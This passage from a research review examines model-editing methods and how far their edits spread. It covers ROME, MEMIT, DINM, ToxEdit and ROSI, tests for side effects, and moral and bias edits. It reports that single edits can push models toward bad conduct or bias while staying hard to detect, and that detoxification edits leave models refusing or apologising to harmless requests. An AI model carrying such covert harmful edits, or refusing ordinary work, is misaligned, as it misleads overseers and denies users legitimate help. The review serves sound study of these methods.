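Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick the layers for MEMIT in six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) starts with a trace of Gemma 2 2B but also compares eight candidate layer ranges by applying MEMIT to the same 1,000 CounterFact records in each.

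Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, traced relations, such as the one between an airport and the city it serves, rather than facts about a named subject. They concluded that early layers are the better place to edit relations, but their evidence is a difference of two test items out of 560. The model preferred the new answer on 41.07% of reworded questions after edits at layer 5, 40.71% after edits at layer 17 and 39.29% with no edit. Neither layer produced an edit that generalised, possibly because the edit is triggered by a specific word. In their published example, the key comes from the word "relation", but the reworded question uses "relationship".

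*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of the rules had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15, so the paper's method edits both groups of layers. A disposition, like a rule, has a general statement and many instances, so a disposition to condemn lying might divide in the same way, between the principle and the case of the doctor. But tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, so the two peaks do not show that an edit needs to change both groups of layers.

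### Truthfulness and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the dispute to a model behaviour, truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. The method then adds a fixed vector to the output of those heads while the model writes.

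With fixed vectors, location seemed to matter a great deal. Applying them to the 16 selected heads made the model's answers clearly more truthful and informative than applying them to 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with rank-one changes to the attention output matrices, which they trained on pairs of true and false answers and restricted to the chosen heads. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and nearly as well as editing all the heads together. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The earlier advantage of the selected heads seems to have come from the weakness of the fixed vectors.

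Wang and Veitch restricted where a single-head edit could write, but its strength could still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit was not fully local. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Their result shows that a comparison between layers can mislead when the editing method is weak, and the main claim about where to edit for toxicity depends on such a comparison. It does not show that every MLP layer would be equally good for a behavioural edit, because these edits changed attention and ROME changes MLPs.

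### DINM: fine-tuning one layer against toxicity

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to refuse harmful requests even inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both need an explicit entity, and a jailbreak several sentences long has no obvious subject. Their own method is DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring).

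DINM takes one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply, runs both replies through the model, and picks the layer where their hidden states are furthest apart. Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer. The two replies differ in nearly every word, so this distance reflects wording and subject matter as well as toxicity. Each layer also adds to the residual stream, so any difference between the hidden states can grow with depth.

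DINM then changes the down-projection matrix of that layer, the same type of matrix that ROME edits, but it does not use ROME's closed-form update. It fine-tunes the whole matrix by gradient descent for a few steps and freezes the rest of the model. There is no key, target value or key covariance, and the change need not be rank-one. The loss has two parts:

loss = c × [−log P(safe reply | harmful prompt)] + KL(edited model, original model, on a harmless request)

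The number c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but it protects the model's behaviour on one harmless request, while C summarises millions of tokens of text. DINM also instructs the model, in a short addition to every prompt, to answer if the request is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues tested DINM on SafeEdit, a benchmark they built from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 jailbreaks. The first row of the table is the average percentage of safe replies when the prompt has a different question from the one used for the edit, a different jailbreak, both, or no jailbreak. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, and the summary score measures overlap with reference summaries.

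| | Llama 2 7B Chat, unedited | With DINM | Mistral 7B, unedited | With DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 43.51 | 86.74 | 47.30 | 96.84 |
| Trivia questions | 55.15 | 53.37 | 51.24 | 47.53 |
| Summaries | 22.29 | 20.22 | 16.43 | 13.01 |
| Fluency | 6.66 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 4.58 |

Part of DINM's gain comes from the added instruction. In an average that includes the prompts used for the edits, the instruction alone raised the share of safe replies from about 44% to 65% in Llama 2 and from 46% to 72% in Mistral, roughly half of DINM's total gain. The edit without the instruction raised it to 82% in Llama 2 and 80% in Mistral.

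To test the choice of layer, Wang and colleagues edited a random layer instead of the one identified as toxic. Safe replies fell from 88.59% to 80.26% in Llama 2 and from 96.55% to 67.88% in Mistral, below Mistral's rate with the instruction alone. They conclude that locating the toxic region plays a significant role. The comparison shows that some layers are worse than others under DINM's settings, but not that the toxic layer is the best one or that toxicity resides there. A different learning rate or more steps might have made the other layers work, as better training did for edits to random heads in the truthfulness experiment.

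Wang and colleagues also argue that DINM erases some of the toxicity in the weights, while ordinary fine-tuning bypasses it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the vectors entering the toxic region shifted and the region itself hardly changed. With DINM, the vectors did not shift, and could not have, because DINM changes nothing before the edited matrix. A probe's measure of toxicity in the region fell by 2.72% after DINM, but this is weak evidence of erasure, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the mechanism hypothetical.

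### Are DINM's side effects minor?

Wang and colleagues describe the damage to general abilities as "relatively minor". They based this on trivia questions and summaries, and measured fluency only on replies to malicious prompts. They also noticed that edited models sometimes refused reasonable questions. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, for example, a model usually responded with an apology and a statement that it had no opinions.

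In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the model ordinary, harmless instructions before and after the edit. They measured how similar the two replies were in meaning, on a scale where 100 means the same. Their own method is called ToxEdit.

| Model | Trivia, unedited | Trivia, DINM | Similarity of harmless replies, DINM | Similarity, ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.83 | 62.98 | 3.92 | 95.36 |
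| Llama 2 7B Chat | 55.15 | 53.37 | 13.55 | 98.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.18 | 59.57 | 66.16 | 94.62 |

DINM lowered Llama 3's trivia score by less than two points, but the edited model's replies to harmless instructions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. When asked what someone should eat when sick, it apologised and then repeated the apology. The edited Llama 2 refused to explain the differences between Python and JavaScript. DINM also gave Llama 3 the highest safety score of any method, 99.40%, but a model that refused every request would score 100%. The safety classifier also labels meaningless repetition as safe.

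The claim that side effects are minor holds for trivia and summaries but not for ordinary requests, at least in the two Llama models. These requests are more like the editing example, since both are instructions to a chat assistant and come with a safety prompt. Testing only on text unlike the editing example can therefore miss most of the damage.

Some of Lu and colleagues' figures call for caution. Their safety, trivia and summary scores for DINM on Llama 2 match the original paper to two decimal places, so they were probably copied rather than independently replicated. Their similarity scores do not appear in that paper. On Mistral, DINM and two other editing methods all have the same trivia score, 59.57, which suggests that the edits hardly affected performance on that test.

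ToxEdit avoids most of the damage by applying its edit only when it detects a harmful request. It copies one down-projection matrix and fine-tunes the copy on a harmful prompt with a safe reply. A linear classifier, trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, uses the hidden state at the last token of each request to detect harmful ones. The model uses the edited copy for those requests and the original matrix for the rest.

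Without the classifier, ToxEdit fails in the same way as DINM. On Llama 3, similarity on harmless instructions fell from 95.36 to 6.71, while the share of safe replies rose slightly, from 98.55% to 99.29%. The specificity therefore comes from the classifier, not from the edit itself. When Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 prompts from other datasets, similarity was only about 65.

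The classifier was placed at the layer where it best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which was between layers 10 and 15 in all three models. This method needs two groups of prompts instead of the subject and single answer that causal tracing requires, so it can be applied to a behaviour. But a layer where a classifier can detect harmfulness is not necessarily the best one to edit. In the truthfulness experiment, the single heads that worked best did not have unusually high probe accuracy.

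### Rank-One Safety Injection

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) also starts from two groups of prompts, but its method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), calculates the edit directly instead of fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream, and ROSI edits the weights to strengthen that direction.

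It runs 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions through the model and averages the residual stream for each group, typically at the last token of the prompt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction s. Abu Shairah and colleagues take it from the layer that gives the most refusals on harmful prompts without changing the model's predictions on harmless ones by more than a fixed limit. They then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, in both the attention and MLP parts:

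W′ = W + α s wᵀ

The number α sets the strength, and w is the mean of the rows of W. Like ROME's update, this is one column times one row. The difference lies in how each method chooses them. For an input k to the edited matrix, the output changes as follows:

ROME: change = (v∗ − Wk∗) × leakage from k∗ to k

ROSI: change = α (wᵀk) × s

ROME's row concentrates the change on one key. ROSI's row, wᵀ, is the average of the rows of W and has no connection with any subject or with harm. The product wᵀk is therefore the average of the entries in the original output, Wk. If that output were (4, −1, 0), the average would be 1 and the edit would add α × s. If it were (−4, 1, 0), the average would be −1 and the edit would subtract α × s. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the edit to push an average input towards refusal, but it changes the output for nearly every input, including harmless ones.

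ROME's edit is tied to a key and ROSI's to an output direction, so ROSI needs no subject and its edit is broader but less specific. ROSI's formula doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so any selectivity has to come from the rest of the model, perhaps because the model is already close to refusing harmful requests and a small push is enough. The same kind of change can also weaken refusal.

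Spreading the change over many layers matters more than finding the best single layer. In Yi 6B and Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the layer s came from improved refusal modestly. Refusal kept rising as Abu Shairah and colleagues widened the range around that layer, and levelled off at 30–40% of the model's layers. The trend was similar when the layers were chosen at random, but results varied widely between sets. In one run, changing a random half of Yi's layers made it refuse every harmful request.

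The next table shows the percentage of 550 harmful instructions that each model refused and the percentage of 512 ordinary instructions that it followed, before and after ROSI. The last two columns show the change in points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests followed | MMLU | BoolQ |
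|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | +0.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
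| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

Most of the models already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so there was more room for improvement on jailbreaks. On the WildJailbreak set, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. The effect also carries over between languages, as a direction taken from English prompts raised Yi's refusal rate for harmful requests in Arabic from 34.6% to 77.8%.

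ROSI can only strengthen a direction that the model already represents. Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied it to Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety rules. In one based on Qwen2.5 3B, ROSI lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 50.0% to 33.6%. The rate rose to 86.0% when the researchers used a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests while they measured the direction s, then removed the prompt for the test.

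Abu Shairah and colleagues call the loss of capability negligible, which is true on MMLU, but BoolQ scores fell in seven of the nine models, by more than two points in four of them. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine, by up to 2.9 points, possibly because pushing a model towards refusal also makes its answers more cautious.

The edit did little harm to most models' handling of ordinary requests, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, failed to follow 8.6% of harmless instructions after the edit, compared with 1.4% before. The test probably understates the problem. A model pushed towards refusal is most likely to fail on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and the test probably includes few of these because its instructions are a random sample from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

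## How far a behavioural edit spreads

A factual edit should not affect other subjects, but an edit to a disposition is useless unless it spreads to other situations. For example, a model that admits mistakes only when the user repeats the sentence from the edit has not become more honest about its mistakes. A test of a behavioural edit therefore has to distinguish wanted spread from unwanted spread.

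### An edit meant to make a model admit mistakes

Suppose someone edits a chat model with the prompt "When a user finds an error in my answer, I" and the target "admit", taking the key from the last word of "an error in my answer". Three kinds of test case would show what the edit has done:

| Test case | Example | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended situation, no shared wording | A recipe from the model had tablespoons of salt instead of teaspoons, and the user writes that dinner was inedible | Admit the wrong quantity and correct it |
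| Near miss | The model has said that 7 × 8 is 56, and the user replies, "There is an error in your answer, it's 54" | Stand by 56 |
| Unrelated input | The user asks for the capital of Peru | Answer "Lima", with no apology |

The leakage formula suggests that ROME would push the model harder towards admitting a mistake after the complaint about 7 × 8, where it was right, than after the complaint about dinner, where it was wrong. The 7 × 8 complaint contains most of the words that supplied the key, while the dinner complaint contains none of them.

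A single score would not show how far a behavioural edit spreads, because a model that apologises to everyone passes every case the edit was meant to change, and a model on which the edit had no effect may pass all the others. The same tests also have to be run on the unedited model, because it may already give in to users who wrongly correct it.

Other near misses use the same vocabulary in a different situation, such as a user confessing their own error or a novelist asking for a character who never admits one. The false accusation is a harder case because it can match a justified complaint word for word and differ only in whether the earlier answer was right.

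### Side effects that CounterFact misses

CounterFact's specificity prompts never mention the edited subject, so they miss much of an edit's spread. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

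CounterFact+ tests how far an edit spreads by putting the edited statement in front of each specificity prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test prompt is then "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The table shows the percentage of prompts passed after a single edit.

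| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

Editing accounts for roughly half of the drop on GPT-J. The model lost 46 points after editing with ROME and 42 with MEMIT, but it also lost 20 points unedited, possibly because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Constrained fine-tuning did worse than MEMIT on the ordinary test but better on the new one.

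A likely cause is that the edited matrix writes its new value at the name "Darrieux", and every later token can attend to that value. When the edit changes a fact, this matters only in texts that mention the subject, but an edit with "I" as its subject could affect most conversations. For the edit about mistakes, the equivalent test would begin with a real error and its correction, then ask an unrelated question, such as the capital of Peru. If the model replied "I apologise, the capital is Lima", the answer would be correct, but the unneeded apology would show that the edit had spread too far.

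The standard specificity score also misses many changes in the model's predictions. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct in one batch. Specificity fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most probable next word stayed the same for only 76.8% of the test prompts. When they varied λ, the weight MEMIT gives to preserving old associations, by a factor of 10,000, specificity stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of unchanged top words ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

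On zsRE the standard score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, even though the top word changed for more than half of the questions. The starting score was already a poor measure of whether the model agreed with the dataset's answers. A second language model judged that unedited Llama 3 agreed on only about a third of a sample of these questions. On the other two thirds, Llama 3 still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right, because the test uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

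Liu and colleagues also compared ten editing methods on both datasets. Ranking the methods by how many top words they left unchanged gave almost the same order on each dataset, while ranking them by the standard scores gave very different orders. AlphaEdit looked about as specific as MEMIT on CounterFact's standard test (87.2% against 87.7%), but it left fewer top words unchanged (71.2% against 76.8%).

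A changed top word is harmless if the reply merely changes from "Lima" to "The capital of Peru is Lima", and the measure does not cover the rest of the reply. It is useful for behaviour because it compares the edited model with the unedited one and so needs no list of correct answers. It would suit the unrelated inputs in the example and would give a clearer result than CounterMoral's neighbourhood scores, which track the probability of one unlikely word. It cannot show whether a change in an intended case was the right change.

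### Consequences that fail to follow

Even a factual edit should spread a little. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

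| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
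| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits, using only questions for which the model had known the original answer. Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND still ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, logical generalisation averaged 26.5% and the two kinds of composition about 38%. Relation specificity was 37.6%, so the model lost most of the other facts about the subject, which the edit should not have changed.

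Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more consequences to update. Edits carried over to aliases much more reliably, with accuracy of 86.8% or above in every setting. This appears to conflict with the finding in *Keys to Robust Edits* that an edit about Slovenia often fails for "Republic of Slovenia". One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues accept an answer that appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

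They also sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA 7B by hand. In 20.5% of them the model gave its old answer, as it would if the edit had not affected that question. In 45% it avoided answering, for instance by writing that the answer was unknown, and in 34.5% it wrote something wrong or irrelevant. So in most failures, the edit had changed the answer, but not to the correct one. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than ROME, by an average of 29 points on LLaMA.

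In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J and used RippleEdits to count how many related facts changed as they should and how many changed when they should have stayed the same. The GLAME method uses a knowledge graph to carry an edit to related facts.

| | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | GLAME |
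|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should change, and did (%) | 60.47 | 58.17 | 66.83 | 68.23 |
| Should stay, but changed (%) | 65.92 | 65.85 | 71.19 | 54.46 |

AlphaEdit produced more of the wanted changes than ROME or MEMIT but also did more damage. GLAME did better on both counts, so the two effects don't always increase together. However, it still disturbed more than half of the facts it should have left unchanged.

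The closer a fact's key was to the edited key, the more often the edit disturbed that fact when it should have stayed the same. When a fact should have changed too, a moderately close key helped, but a very close one could hurt if the facts needed different answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations across existing facts.

They also derive a limit that applies directly to near misses. Suppose a matrix change must shift the output at key k by a vector r and leave the output at a second key untouched. Let d be the cosine similarity of the two keys, and measure the size of the change by how far it can stretch a vector of length one. Rearranged, their limit is:

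size of the change ≥ |r| / (|k| √(1 − d²))

If the two keys are at right angles, their similarity d is 0 and protecting the second key does not require a larger change. The change must be at least 1.25 times as large when d is 0.6, about 2.3 times when d is 0.9 and about 7 times when d is 0.99. When d is 1, no matrix can make the edit and also protect the second key.

A justified complaint and a false accusation that use the same words could easily have very similar keys. The keys would differ only if attention had already brought in information about whether the earlier answer was right. Without that information, the edited layer must treat both complaints the same way. If the information is present but weak, making the layer respond differently to them takes a large update, which can disturb other inputs more.

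### Testing beyond a list of prompts

Any list of prompts covers only the side effects its compilers thought of. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by testing models on noisy vectors instead of sentences. They take the vectors that represent a CounterFact prompt's tokens at the model's input and add random noise to those of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. They run the result through the original and edited models, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two models' final internal states, multiplied by 100. They make 6,000 noisy inputs from 2,000 prompts. For a second score, they make the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary prompts about related matters.

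After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the similarity on noisy inputs was 83.7 for MEMIT, 83.3 for AlphaEdit and 52.1 for ROME. AlphaEdit scored seven points higher than MEMIT on CounterFact's own specificity test, but it had no advantage on noisy inputs. These scores reflect any damage that builds up over many edits, especially for ROME, which applied its edits one at a time, so they do not show how far a single edit spreads.

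It is also unclear how much similarity is desirable. If a little noise is added to "is located in" in the prompt "The Space Needle is located in", the key stays the same and the edit writes its full change. This is the right result if the noisy prompt is still about location, but the score counts it as drift. Liu and colleagues also use the noisy inputs to penalise change during editing. Making this penalty ten times stronger raised specificity on CounterFact from 78.3% to 80.5% and lowered generalisation from 90.4% to 89.4%. Penalising all change near the edited prompt also limits some of the wanted spread.

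For the edit about mistakes, noise around "an error in my answer" might reveal side effects that nobody would have thought to list. It is unlikely to reach the complaint about the ruined dinner, which is close in meaning but shares no words with that phrase, so someone still has to write the intended cases.

### BehaviorBench

The most direct evidence on the spread of moral edits comes from BehaviorBench, which Huang and colleagues introduce in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. It consists of 1,001 scenarios from existing ethics datasets, in three tiers:

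| Tier | What it tests | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral sensitivity | Noticing what matters morally in everyday situations | 100 from Social Chemistry 101 |
| 2. Moral judgement | Judging fairly clear cases | 500 from ETHICS, 200 from Jiminy Cricket (text-based games), 100 clear cases from MoralChoice |
| 3. Moral agency | Choosing what to do in a dilemma | 101 ambiguous cases from MoralChoice |

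The MoralChoice edits change what the model says it would do, while the other edits change how it judges an action. In one scenario, students discuss who contributed what to a group project. An edit towards good conduct makes the model give its teammates credit, and an edit towards bad conduct makes it exaggerate its own contribution.

Huang and colleagues compared ROME with a form of fine-tuning and with prompt instructions on nine models with public weights. ROME and fine-tuning were the most effective at making models behave either better or worse, and MEMIT and LoRA did about as well in further tests. Scenarios about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, and those about duties were the hardest. The researchers tried only prompting on commercial models from 2025 and earlier, because outsiders couldn't edit their weights, so those results have no bearing on ROME. On these models,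 instructions to behave well worked better than instructions to behave badly, and the bad instructions had less effect on newer models.

They then made a single edit and measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of other scenarios where its answer matches the dataset's label. One edit could raise or lower accuracy across a whole dataset, and ROME and fine-tuning shifted it more than the prompt did. Edits to conduct and edits to verdicts had similar effects.

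### Can an edit be both precise and broad?

Huang and colleagues claim that these edits are precise and that they shift a model's "global moral alignment". These claims conflict under their own definition of a successful edit, which requires the model to give the new answer on inputs about the edited scenario and exactly the old answer on every other input. An edit about a group project that also changes what the model says about a patient or a stolen wallet fails the second requirement.

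The claims are compatible if "precise" means only that the model gives the chosen answer in the chosen scenario. But that is efficacy, and an edit can have perfect efficacy while changing everything else. A more interesting reading is that the edit spreads through moral questions but not beyond them. A behavioural edit should ideally do something like this, and the paper's capability tests partly check for it. However, they leave out similar cases where the edit should not apply. For example, a model edited to share credit should not start crediting teammates who did nothing, and it should still be able to write a boastful character in a play.

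Both results come from single edits of the same kind, and no setting controls whether an edit is local or global. Someone who wanted to correct only the model's conduct in group projects would also get the broad shift.

An edit could also change accuracy without changing the model's moral outlook. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels, so a model that gives the same answer to every question scores about 50%. If the unedited model scored 80% and an edit made it favour one answer regardless of the case, accuracy would fall by up to 30 points, which would look like moral decline. Gains after edits towards good conduct are harder to explain this way when the model starts above 50%. The wording of the tests may also contribute to the shift, since the open-ended MoralChoice questions begin with the same phrase, "How would you behave", which could give their keys something in common. Testing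 an edit with a morally neutral target on the same scenarios would show how much of the shift comes from the format.

### One biased edit and unrelated topics

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar spread in social bias. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, they used ROME to write one stereotyped sentence into Llama 3 8B, then tested the model on questions about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. A typical question mentions a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and asks for the gender of the secretary. The text gives no clue, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

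Injecting a single sentence about gender into a model raised its bias score for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation, on average over five injected sentences. Fine-tuning one layer had similar effects, while putting the sentence in the prompt did much less. Chen and colleagues call the result a catastrophic loss of fairness.

The higher bias scores could reflect a greater readiness to guess rather than prejudice. The score counts every answer except "unknown" or its equivalent as biased, whichever group the model names. In the paper's notation, the edit itself replaces the answer "Unknown" with the name of a group. If the edit made the model generally less willing to answer "unknown", scores would rise on all five subjects, even if the model's guesses were evenly divided between the groups. That would still be unwanted spread and would still produce unfounded answers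 about people, but the remedy might differ from the remedy for prejudice. Counting how many of the new answers follow the stereotype would distinguish the two explanations.

The edit about mistakes could go wrong in a similar way. Its target, "admit", might make the model more agreeable in general. It would then admit more real mistakes, accept more false accusations and perhaps agree with more of the user's political opinions. The edit would still pass a test that contained only real mistakes.

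### BehaviorBench's capability checks

Huang and colleagues say that their edits leave the model's general abilities almost intact, and that this makes a malicious edit hard to notice. They tested Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), factual questions (NaturalQuestions), maths word problems (GSM8K) and inference from one sentence to another (NLI). Scores are percentages, and the post-edit scores are averages over five single edits.

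| Llama 3 8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |
| ROME, towards bad conduct | 61.76 | 33.52 | 99.56 | 84.56 |
| ROME, towards good conduct | 61.00 | 33.12 | 99.44 | 84.48 |
| Fine-tuning, towards bad conduct | 61.16 | 33.20 | 99.60 | 85.12 |
| Fine-tuning, towards good conduct | 61.36 | 32.68 | 99.60 | 85.08 |
| Prompt, towards bad conduct | 62.00 | 33.56 | 99.40 | 85.20 |
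| Prompt, towards good conduct | 62.00 | 33.44 | 99.40 | 85.20 |

ROME's largest loss is 1.2 points, on BoolQ. Taken at face value, the table supports the claim that one edit does little damage to short answers of this kind.

However, the GSM8K baseline is not believable. The model scored 99.60% before editing, which means two wrong answers if each test had 500 questions, as would fit the scores before editing. GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, but the prompt told the model to reply in numerals with no additional context, which left no room for working. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers only 62% of yes-or-no questions correctly is very unlikely to solve nearly all of these problems without writing out the steps.

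Chen and colleagues report the same 99.60% for Llama 3 8B before editing, but Baixiang Huang and Kai Shu worked on both papers, so the match is not independent confirmation. Both studies may have used the same faulty scoring procedure. It may have accepted almost any numeral as correct, in which case an edited model that could no longer do arithmetic would also score close to 100%.

The rows for the prompt method are also open to doubt, because five different edits gave identical scores on BoolQ, GSM8K and NLI. Chen and colleagues report the same three scores whether the prompts contained misinformation, bias or corrected facts. Different instructions would normally change at least a few answers out of hundreds. The tests may have been run without the instruction in the prompt, in which case these rows show the unedited model's scores.

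Until someone explains the baseline, the GSM8K scores are not evidence that mathematical reasoning survived. That leaves only NLI to support the claim that reasoning was preserved, and ROME lost about 0.7 points there. All four tests require very short answers, and scores on such answers barely reflected the damage DINM did to Llama 3's ordinary replies. The tests also cover only single edits, and repeated edits do far more damage.

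### Nobody has settled what an edit should change

All these tests depend on someone knowing which answers should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* uses hand-written rules for 54 relations and covers only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. In one of their examples, an edit moves Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum should then be in France too, and people in Rome might speak French. Whether Italy needs a new capital, or the Roman Empire becomes part of French history, depends on how one imagines the move happened.

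*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats this as a defect in model editing as a whole, which it says "stands on shaky theoretical ground". Researchers have borrowed their aim from the philosophy of belief revision, the study of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. The paper lists twelve open problems with this aim, in three groups. Some concern the definition of the task, since people want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Others concern benchmarks, which include claims as imprecise as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". The rest concern whether language models have beliefs that can be edited.

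Each of these problems is worse when the edit targets a disposition rather than a fact. A new fact has logical consequences, as when a player's new football team determines which league he plays in, but logic does not determine whether a model that has learned to admit its mistakes should also volunteer doubts about answers that are probably right, or point out mistakes in the user's work. If the model has no general attitude to its own mistakes, only separate habits for code, recipes and arithmetic, it is unclear what a single edit would change.

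Whoever commissions an edit can settle some of this beforehand by writing down the intended cases, the near misses and the unrelated inputs, and holding some of each back for testing. A developer can decide that 7 × 8 should stay 56 without resolving the philosophical debate about belief revision. A written scope also stops researchers from deciding after the fact that an unexpected change was generalisation.

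Moral accuracy on BehaviorBench isn't a useful measure where people disagree about the right answer. In one of the benchmark's dilemmas, a family asks a doctor to end the suffering of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset lists refusal as the good action and euthanasia as the bad one. An edit that moved the model from refusing to agreeing would lower the model's moral accuracy, although many people would consider the new answer more humane.

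## Damage to general capabilities from one edit and from many

A model edited to condemn lying should still be able to do arithmetic, follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whether it can depends largely on how many edits it has received. A single ordinary edit has almost no measurable effect on general skills. Occasionally one edit breaks the model outright, which researchers have traced to a fault in the original ROME code. Edits that are harmless alone can ruin a model once dozens or hundreds have accumulated.

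### One ordinary edit

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote CounterFact facts into Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B one after another. Along the way, they retested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge). No score fell by more than 0.6 points after one edit with ROME or MEMIT, or by more than 0.9 points after ten. Several scores were slightly higher after ten edits, so changes of this size are probably noise.

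In one GSM8K problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama 2 correctly gave a total of 366. After ten edits with either method, its working was the same word for word.

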